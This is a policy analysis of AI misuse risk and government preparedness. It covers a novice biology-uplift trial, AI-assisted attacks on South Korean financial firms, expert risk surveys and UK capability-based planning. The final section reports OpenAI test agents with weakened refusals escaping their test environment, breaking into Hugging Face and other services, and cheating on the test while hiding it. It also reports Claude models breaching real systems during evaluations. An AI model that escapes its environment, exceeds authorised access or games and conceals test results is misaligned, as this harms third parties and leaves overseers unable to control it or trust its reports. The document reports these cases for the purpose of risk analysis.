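AI models answer written questions about laboratory work very well, in some tests better than specialists. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this ability helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

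Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that doesn't cause disease, and measuring genetic material. Nobody taught them how to do the work. The main test was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

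This difference could easily be chance. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting beginners' success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. They calculate that a trial like theirs would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

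Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true figure under their statistical model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. So these models probably helped beginners somewhat, but probably did not triple their success.

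The trial tested models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. Those models gave useful step-by-step guidance on growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and beginners struggled to get accurate answers from them. Later models may make fewer of these mistakes, but only a new trial with current models could show how much has changed. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools had already improved by the time they published, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Some obstacles would remain even with better models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching. The trial also spared participants the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

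### The rare capable attacker

Even a new trial of this kind would measure the average benefit to beginners, but a catastrophe needs only one success, probably by someone unusual. Suppose 1,000 people want to make a biological weapon, and 990 of them are beginners who have no real chance with or without AI. The other ten are trained scientists, and AI raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 2%. The expected number of successful attacks then doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. A trial that picked 153 of the 1,000 at random would include only one or two of the scientists and would almost certainly find no effect.

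Nobody knows whether AI helps trained people this much. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more out of the same model because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask better follow-up questions. Experts also need less help, however. History suggests that training makes attackers more dangerous without making success likely. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also had trained scientists, as well as plenty of money. It killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts at biological attacks failed.

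### How developers rate their own models

Companies have to decide on safeguards before anyone has properly tested how much harm their models could enable. Several set thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger protection. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic and OpenAI have used a lower threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, and a higher one for models that could help with new and more dangerous weapons.

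In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the Boston trial, where beginners got at most modest help from AI. This shows that a company can take precautions long before anyone has evidence of real danger. It doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because the trial could not rule out a sizeable benefit.

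The ratings have risen since then. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's system card, a document on its abilities and safety tests. In November, the company judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

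Anthropic's ratings are useful evidence that its models have become more capable in biology, but weaker evidence about how many people could now make a weapon, because the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and sells the model. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the international report found that AI can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments. How much this adds to the real danger remained very uncertain, according to the report, given the practical barriers to producing such weapons.

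### The attacks on South Korean finance

Between late September and early October 2026, someone broke into a series of South Korean financial firms and stole customers' data. The American security company CrowdStrike found servers the attacker had used and reported on them in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that folders the attacker had left open on these servers contained records of sessions with AI tools.

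The attacker mainly used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that connects to an AI model to test the defences of computer networks. The attacker used it both to find weaknesses and to break into particular services, mainly with a model from DeepSeek. The attacker also used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, with models from two other companies, and asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. Because the attacker could switch between so many suppliers, losing an account with one of them would probably not have stopped the campaign. The attacker also apparently did not need a model with the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

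CrowdStrike believes, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Personal details in one session pointed to a 26-year-old in southern China. But Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reports that a man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter.

*AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that the South Korean regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records by 14 October. The records included names and national identity numbers, but the regulator had found no evidence that the attackers had obtained account or card numbers. Two weeks later the total was at least 20 firms, according to *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (Jun, 2026).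 One of them, a brokerage, had lost data on 38,490 customers, including encrypted account numbers. Investigators had not identified who carried out the later attacks, and AI use was only suspected, so the total may cover more than one campaign.

The attacks may also have frightened customers. Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion won on 11 October, or about 3%. Deposits rise and fall for many reasons, so the attacks may explain only part of the drop.

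The attacks were serious crimes but not a catastrophe. A break-in at one South Korean company, Lotte Card, exposed the data of nearly 3 million customers in 2025. The 2026 campaign was unusual because one person seems to have reached so many firms. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told reporters that AI allowed "one human to target many customers in a very short period of time". CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the number of victims supports his claim.

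State-backed hackers use similar methods. In late October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a group that used ARTEX, DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack several high-value targets. Check Point Research's *KONNI Targets Developers with AI Malware* (2026) reports that a group aligned with North Korea used malware written by AI. The South Korean security company Genians found that another North Korean group, Kimsuky, experimented with several AI tools, including models that run on the user's own computers.

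Attackers' abilities are also changing faster than official assessments. In February 2026, the international report judged that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Later that year, an AI agent system carried out an entire break-in at Hugging Face, though that incident was not misuse. Planners should therefore expect any list of what attackers cannot do with AI to go out of date within months.

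### Whether ordinary security is enough

Many security specialists think familiar defences can contain the threat. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, interviewed several of them after AI agents had broken out of their developers' control. They mostly discussed loss of control, but some of their arguments also apply to misuse. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, said companies could monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complained that people were using the incidents to argue that AI would destroy humanity, when businesses should have been strengthening their systems.

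Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin called it "not a credible warning" because it left out how the agents would break into machines, stay on them and escape the police. It is reasonable to hold warnings about misuse to the same standard. A planner who wants money to prepare for an attack on the power grid should be able to outline the steps and say which existing defence would fail at each one.

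A criminal can misuse an AI model without the model escaping. The South Korean attacker just connected a free program to models that were already available. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, points out that the most capable models need extremely expensive computers, so they can't copy themselves onto ordinary machines and run there. That is a good reply to fears of an escaped model, but it is less reassuring about misuse.

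The inspections in South Korea partly support the specialists. Regulators checked 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130, or 23.4%. According to Park, common problems included missing security updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring, which firms know how to fix. But many firms hadn't made such fixes even though officials had repeatedly called for them after earlier breaches, which suggests that getting every firm to use established controls is much harder than showing that they can work.

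Low-cost automated attacks make this gap more harmful. At the South Korean rate, a team of hackers with time to examine ten firms a month would find two or three with deficiencies. An attacker with software that can examine all 555 would find 130, though not every deficiency lets an attacker in. If only 2% of the firms had deficiencies, the same software would find 11, so AI also makes improving security more valuable.

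None of this shows that AI could turn a cyberattack into a disaster on the scale that worst-case planners discuss. The costliest known cyberattack, NotPetya in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. An attacker using AI might plausibly do several times as much by hitting many companies at once. Planners have no precedent for a cyberattack that kills thousands of people, so to treat one as plausible they would need the kind of detailed argument Martin asks for.

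### What the experts expect

The two largest recent efforts to collect expert opinion are a review of the scientific evidence by Bengio and colleagues and a survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The review had an advisory panel whose members came from 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The survey collected numerical estimates using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

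The study ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

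Of the risks in the study, "weapons and cyberattacks" was the closest to misuse. On average, the experts gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies did nothing new (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), and a 12% chance if they made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger. When asked to name their three greatest concerns, the experts chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, but only 26.8% of them did so.

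The confidence interval of 15% to 27% shows how precisely the study measured the average, not the range in which most experts' answers fell. An average of 21% could come from a panel in which everybody says 21%, or from one in which a fifth say 89% and the rest say 4%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. Experts can look at past cases of cybercrime, but they have no historical rate to start from when they estimate dangers without precedent.

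The 21% also covers much more than criminals using chatbots. The category includes military programmes for autonomous weapons. An attack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe. The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general, because some members volunteered and all of them rated the dangers they specialise in. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. In forecasting tournaments, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. These figures are not directly comparable, because one tournament's definition required 800 million deaths.

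If the danger is the same every year, a 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. In the earlier break-even illustration, that would justify the $2 billion preparedness programme if an attack cost $1 trillion, but not if it cost $100 billion, the study's threshold for a catastrophe. If the experts' estimate is ten times too high, the programme isn't justified even at $1 trillion, unless it brings other benefits. The survey is good evidence that many informed people take the worst case seriously, but it can't give a government a reliable probability.

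### What a quiet record can tell a planner

Capable AI has been widely available since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and nobody has used it to cause a catastrophe. That is some evidence of safety, but not much. Suppose an official thinks the annual chance of a catastrophic attack is either 1% or 10%, and considers the two equally likely. The chance of four years without such an attack is 96% if the true figure is 1%, and 66% if it is 10%. After those four years, the official should still think there is a 41% chance that the higher figure is right.

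Even this overstates how much the record shows, because it treats the four years as alike. The models of 2023 could do far less than those of 2026, so an uneventful 2023 is weak evidence about what an attacker could do now. For the same reason, each new generation of models makes the earlier record weaker evidence.

Sceptics have a better argument based on a longer history. Terrorists have very rarely attempted mass killing with biological weapons in the past few decades, although some countries knew how to make them long before modern AI. This suggests that few people both want to do it and are able to. AI may enable more people to do it, but there is no obvious reason why it would make more people want to. This history supports a low estimate of the danger, but planners can't tell how many people wanted to attack and gave up because it was too difficult.

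### Likelier harms

Some critics accept that a catastrophe is possible but object that planners who focus on weapons of mass destruction neglect harms people already suffer. On misuse, the international report gives particular attention to extortion, cyberattacks and non-consensual sexual images, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Saeri and colleagues originally planned to count $10 billion in losses as catastrophic, but raised the threshold to $100 billion because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year.

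The objection is serious because governments have limited attention and money, as the fall in US spending on disaster preparedness after September 11 showed. A ministry that assigns its few AI specialists to biological weapons may have nobody left to help fraud victims. Work on common crimes also produces evidence sooner. A government can see within a year or two whether losses fall after it tries a new measure against AI fraud, but it may never find out whether its plans for an engineered pandemic would have worked.

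A more likely harm isn't automatically a higher priority. Fraud that costs $10 billion every year and a 1% annual chance of a $1 trillion attack have the same expected annual cost. Banks and insurers also have a reason to fight fraud because they often pay for it, whereas no company would bear more than a small part of the cost of a pandemic. That is a good reason for governments to spend more on extreme threats than private firms do. But governments still shouldn't neglect people who have lost privacy or dignity, because the companies whose tools were used may lose nothing.

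How much the two goals compete depends on the threat. They overlap a great deal in cybersecurity, because a bank that installs updates and monitors its network is better protected against both a lone thief and a hostile state. They overlap less in biology. Vaccines and disease surveillance don't help victims of everyday AI crimes such as extortion, so the case for funding them has to rest on natural outbreaks and the small chance of a deliberate one.

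## How governments turn worst cases into plans

A government that accepts a worst case as plausible still has to decide what to buy, whom to train and who will be in charge. Sceptics doubt that it can do this sensibly for an attack nobody can predict. Britain is a good test case because its government explains much of its method in public.

### From a secret assessment to a public register

The British process starts with a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the department that coordinates the government, each risk has one responsible ministry, which consults experts, writes a reasonable worst-case scenario and estimates its likelihood and impact. Panels of specialists, each with an independent chair, then challenge the estimates. The government leaves out the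 most sensitive material and publishes the rest as the National Risk Register. The July 2026 edition has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

The UK government scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2 to 1%, 3 means 1 to 5%, 4 means 5 to 25%, and 5 means above 25%. For impact, officials consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services, and base the score mainly on the most severe consequences.

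Two risks with the same likelihood score may not be equally likely, because the score covers two years for attacks and five for other risks. An attack scored 4 has a roughly 2.5 to 13% chance of happening in any one year, whereas a flood scored 4 has a roughly 1 to 6% chance.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the classified assessment also leaves out emerging risks with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. They argue that this threshold and the short time horizon exclude the kind of new and uncertain danger that advanced AI presents. But the threshold is so low that it can hardly be what excludes AI. The lowest of the tournament forecasts mentioned earlier, made in 2022, was 0.01% by 2030, or about 1 in 80,000 a year, which is still above the threshold. An attack that killed thousands would presumably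 be more likely than the far larger catastrophe in that forecast.

Another weakness is at the bottom of the scale, where a score of 1 covers every likelihood from the floor up to 0.2%. One attack can therefore be 100 times as likely as another with the same score, and a protective measure might be worth buying against the more likely attack but not against the other.

The time horizon is a more serious problem for AI. In a ministerial statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that continued for two years, the tasks would become about 28 times as long. A ministry that planned for an attacker with today's models would have an outdated plan well before the two years were up. The government now updates its classified assessment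 on a rolling basis, which should help if ministries revise their plans as the assessment changes.

### How Britain classifies AI

British planners distinguish acute risks, which are sudden events such as a fire or a terrorist attack, from chronic risks, which gradually damage the economy, security or way of life. They use a separate method for chronic risks. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, and the 2025 register also called AI a chronic risk.

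In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Jarvis (2026), replied that the government kept all its risks under review and had already referred to AI as a chronic risk, but he did not commit to adding loss of control. In the new register, published in July, the government still classed AI as a chronic risk.

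The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) reports seven new risks, but the government's documents together name eight. Three are cyberattacks, on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The other five are interference in democracy, disruption to data infrastructure, a widespread failure of digital systems, disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network.

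None of the eight is a risk from AI itself. Officials treat AI as making other risks worse, for example by helping criminals automate cyberattacks, and each ministry must show how AI affects the acute risks it is responsible for. This approach is reasonable for misuse, because the register already covers biological attacks and cyberattacks, and a town without drinking water needs the same tankers whether or not the attacker used an AI model. It works less well for loss of control, because no entry in the register fits that risk. Even for misuse, tankers don't help officials identify the model behind an attack or cut off the attacker's access to it.

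The new scenarios may also be too small. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a water scenario in which an attacker takes over the control systems of a single company and recovery takes several months. Officials give it a 5 to 25% likelihood and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The attacks on South Korean finance reached at least 16 firms within weeks. If AI let one person do the same to water companies, a plan built around a single company would provide far too few water tankers.

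Ministers have since gone further than the register. In September, Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. The programmes add to the government's internal check of its response capabilities, which Mengesha and colleagues had described a month earlier as the only active British route for preparing for sudden AI emergencies. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually handle.

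The £115 million is small next to what the government has promised for biological threats in general, which includes about £1 billion for pandemic preparedness and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. Most of Britain's protection against a disease engineered with AI help will therefore come from programmes that ministers can justify by natural outbreaks alone.

The pressure on these plans is growing. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Victims getting better at recognising AI could explain part of the rise, but planners can't safely assume that it explains all of it.

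### What a single scenario leaves out

An influenza pandemic topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, and the government had made detailed plans for one. The pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus instead, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that the planners had not allowed for people who spread the disease without feeling ill. The official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had focused on coping with a disease that was already widespread, and had no system for large-scale testing and contact tracing. Their stockpile of antiviral flu drugs was little use. The masks and gloves they had stored for flu did help in early 2020, but they had stored no gowns.

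Britain's 2017 register had a separate entry for other new diseases, with a worst case of several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The planners had one detailed scenario for a disease that spreads like flu and another for an outbreak that doctors contain, but none in between for a new disease that doctors could not contain.

The Cabinet Office says planners now consider all five ways a disease can spread, including contaminated food and insect bites as well as the air. It is also reviewing the method behind the classified assessment so that ministries consider several scenarios for a risk, with changes from 2027.

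Planners could make the same mistake with AI misuse. If they choose a scenario in which a beginner gets a closed model to explain how to make a virus, they might rely on the developer's filters and account checks, which would do nothing against a trained scientist running an open-weight model on a private computer.

A specialised plan is still worthwhile if the attack it is designed for is likely enough. Suppose the most likely kind of attack has a 20% chance of occurring, and a plan designed for it would prevent 80% of the harm. On average, that plan prevents 16% of the harm. A general capability that prevents only 30% of the harm, but works in nine cases out of ten, prevents 27%. The specialised plan is better only if its scenario has more than about a 34% chance of being the right one. Planners can often be that confident about floods, which come back to the same rivers, but not about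 AI misuse.

Using more scenarios doesn't help much if they are nearly all alike. In the years after September 11, the US Department of Homeland Security wrote 15 national planning scenarios and used them to work out which capabilities the country needed. Mengesha and colleagues count 12 of them as related to terrorism. The other three were an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane. A capability that helps against terrorists could score well on that list even if it was useless in every natural disaster. The scenarios also stayed the same for years while the threats changed.

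### Planning for functions

Capability-based planning means preparing functions that help in many scenarios, rather than preparing for the one thought most likely. Defence ministries have used it since the early 2000s. Britain does something similar in its internal National Capabilities Assessment, which compares 23 response capabilities with the demands of its worst-case scenarios. In 2026 the government set up its first team to challenge the assessment's conclusions.

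Mengesha and colleagues have worked out how a government could apply the method to AI. They cover four classes of scenario, which are biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each class they choose three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers.

For biology, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether the person is authorised to use the AI for that purpose, and whether few or many people have access to it. One combination might be a terrorist group using a widely available open-weight model, and another a licensed company whose AI-designed virus escapes by accident. Covering all eight combinations makes planners who would otherwise write only about terrorists consider accidents too. When several scenarios fit the same combination, the researchers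 pick the more severe one, so the method still leans towards worst cases.

Each capability is an action plus a target, such as "contain" and "deployed models". The raters judge every capability against every scenario. They break a scenario into a series of moments and choose the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know enough to act, and the action could reach its target. Three of their judgements are yes-or-no gates:

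- **Applicable (A):** the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- **Deployable (D):** a competent government could improvise it in time, without special preparation.
- **Necessary (N):** nothing else could realistically replace it, so the response fails without it.

The other two are scales from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) runs from no noticeable difference (1) to changing the course of the crisis (3). Externalities (X) covers the side effects of the government's own action, from money and effort only (1) to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger (3). Failing the "deployable" gate means the government has to build the capability before the crisis, not that the capability is bad.

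A government can then apply whatever decision rule it prefers. For no-regret measures, Mengesha and colleagues count the scenarios in which a capability applies, is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects:

|{s : A ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2}|

Here, s is a scenario, ∧ means "and", and the vertical bars mean "the number of". The table shows the results for three capabilities and four scenarios, using invented ratings.

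| Capability | Engineered outbreak | Attack on hospitals | Stolen frontier model | AI agents out of control | No-regret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis team with clear authority | E 2, X 1 | E 2, X 1 | E 2, X 1 | E 2, X 1 | 4 |
| Power to cut off cloud computing | does not apply | E 3, X 3 | E 2, X 2 | E 3, X 2 | 2 |
| Vaccine stockpile | E 3, X 1 | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply | 1 |

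Cutting off cloud computing would stop the attack on hospitals, but it would also take down the hospitals' own systems, so that scenario doesn't count toward the measure's score. The crisis team ranks first because it helps a little in every scenario. If a government wanted only decisive measures and so required an effectiveness of 3, the crisis team would drop to last with a score of 0, and the other two measures would score 1 each.

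The example also shows weaknesses in the rule. Mengesha and colleagues want no-regret capabilities to be "useful whatever future arrives and never backfiring". But the power to cut off computing backfires in one scenario, and the rule leaves that scenario out of the count instead of subtracting for it. The rule also ignores cost. A $10 million crisis team and a $10 billion stockpile would rank equally if they helped in the same number of scenarios, so a finance ministry would still need something like the break-even test.

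The choice of scenarios also matters a great deal. If two more outbreaks joined the table, the vaccine stockpile's count would rise from 1 to 3 and exceed the count for the power to cut off computing, though neither capability had changed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios acts as the weighting. Sunstein's objection to treating unknown possibilities as equally likely therefore also applies here. The list is still arbitrary, but the axes let a critic see which questions the planners asked and propose others.

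### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 capabilities but rated only 13 themselves, each at most twice. A full assessment against 28 scenarios would cover 1,820 pairings, or 5,460 judgements if three experts rated each one. They also tried using language models as raters, but say someone must first check the models against human experts. They consider their results tentative and intend them mainly as a demonstration.

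Coordinating government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every decision rule. The researchers suggest that if a larger study confirms this, a government could start preparing before its members agree on how likely a catastrophe is or how much risk to accept. That would be valuable because disagreement about probabilities stalls much of the debate.

But the agreement between the rules is less impressive than it looks, because four of the five require a capability to be at least partly effective and so were likely to produce similar rankings. The fifth rule, which counts only decisive capabilities, gave a different order. Getting institutions to act together qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain deployed models qualified in 32%, more than any other capability. A government choosing between better coordination and stronger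 powers over AI companies therefore still has to decide what it is trying to achieve.

The raters' estimates of what governments could improvise are more useful. They thought governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. They estimated the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. Countries already have public health agencies and cyber defence teams. If these figures are roughly right, most governments are better placed to handle misuse than loss of control, and much of the work on misuse is strengthening existing institutions.

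In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 28%. The raters judged that few biological scenarios required so many. A government prepared for a global biological catastrophe would also already have every listed capability that they thought necessary for an outbreak that threatened human survival. For loss of control, four more capabilities became necessary only when human survival was at stake, and all four were ways to contain AI models or the computers they run on. A planner who favored maximin would buy those four first.

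The method's largest gap is that it covers only what a government would need. The raters assume a generally competent state, so someone still has to check what a particular country can do. The scenarios also fit some futures better than others. The British government's science office published five possible AI futures for 2030, and the researchers found that each of their scenarios was possible in at least two. But only 14% were possible in the future where AI develops slowly, so a government that expects slow progress has good reason to spend less.

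The pilot does support some cheap steps. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance, and checking whether officials have working contacts at AI developers and allied regulators. Britain normally gives each risk to one ministry, an arrangement the government decided to keep after the COVID-19 inquiry. In a national power cut, the energy ministry would work to restore supply while other ministries dealt with the effects on hospitals and schools. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals could belong to the health ministry, the police or the cyber agency, and officials would lose time if they had to settle that during the attack.

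### Planning in the United States

When Wasil and colleagues made their recommendations in 2024, the US government had recently begun requiring developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025, removing one way officials could have noticed a danger early.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mostly adds AI to existing arrangements. It calls for the federal cybersecurity agency to cover AI in its incident-handling instructions, and for the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where companies can share information about AI threats. Under the plan, federally funded laboratories must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. If governments can handle much AI misuse with existing institutions, as the British pilot suggests, this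 is a sensible place to start.

American think tanks have tried to fill the remaining gaps. In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security argued that managing AI's dangers would support American leadership in the technology, a case that may appeal to officials who distrust precaution. RAND, a research organisation with long experience of military planning, published an outline for responding to loss of control in October 2025. A later RAND paper considered extreme ways to stop a runaway AI system, such as shutting down much of the internet. It found that they might not work and could do enormous damage, which would give them the worst possible score for side effects on the scales above.

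Mengesha and colleagues object that the RAND outline and the study by Wasil and colleagues each examine one kind of danger in depth and leave out the rest. That is true, but a detailed plan for one danger can still produce capabilities that help with others. For example, the hotline that Wasil and colleagues wanted would be just as useful to an engineer who discovered a theft as to one who discovered a model resisting shutdown.

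American planning as a whole may be moving in the opposite direction from Britain's. In March 2025 Trump ordered officials to create a national risk register and to shift critical infrastructure policy from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one. Concentrating on the most likely dangers saves money when planners know which ones they are, but British planners in 2019 mistakenly thought they knew.

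### China's emergency system

China's general emergency plan covers AI, unlike Britain's register of acute risks. The Communist Party and the State Council, the country's cabinet, revised the National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025 and included AI safety alongside dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. In April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. That September, a national standards committee published a guide for companies on classifying and handling generative AI incidents.

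China divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order, and grades each on a four-level scale. The more serious the emergency, the higher the tier of government that takes charge. On paper, this settles who leads, a question that Mengesha and colleagues found open in Britain. The state can also give orders to companies quickly, which would help if officials had to take a dangerous model offline. This power would help much less with open-weight models, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones.

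China's experience with COVID-19 shows the danger of judging a country's preparedness by its plans. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the government built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to the national authorities. When the new virus appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019, local officials restricted reporting, and police reprimanded doctors who had warned their colleagues. China had the reporting system it needed, but the people who should have used it were afraid of the consequences. City officials who had promoted a local AI company would have the same reason to keep quiet if its model helped an attacker. An exercise is unlikely to reveal this problem, because participants don't risk their careers by reporting bad news.

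## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

Several AI incidents in 2026 put governments under pressure that no exercise can create. They are a chance to test the prediction that a major incident will force governments to act. The best-known one did limited damage and was not a case of misuse, but American lawmakers were demanding new rules within a day or so of learning its cause.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

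On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had reported the break-in to the police. Hugging Face could tell from more than 17,000 logged events that AI agents had carried out the break-in, but it could not tell whose model they were running on.

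Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own. The company had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks and had weakened their usual refusals for the test. The models left the test environment, broke into Hugging Face and took answers to the test from its database. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and a research prototype, which OpenAI said it had never meant to release and had since deactivated. On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had also entered one account on each of four other online services.

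Hugging Face contained the attack on its systems, but nobody at OpenAI had asked for it, so this was loss of control during testing, at least in the broad sense. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Only OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, although news reports differ on this. OpenAI's statement names no other company's models, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also says that OpenAI's models accessed Hugging Face. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, wrongly attributes the break-in to models from both companies. Anthropic's models had broken into three other organisations.

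At a Senate hearing in September, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter also said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

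### Incidents that nobody had noticed

Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In the most serious case, the models obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. When Anthropic published its findings, it had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

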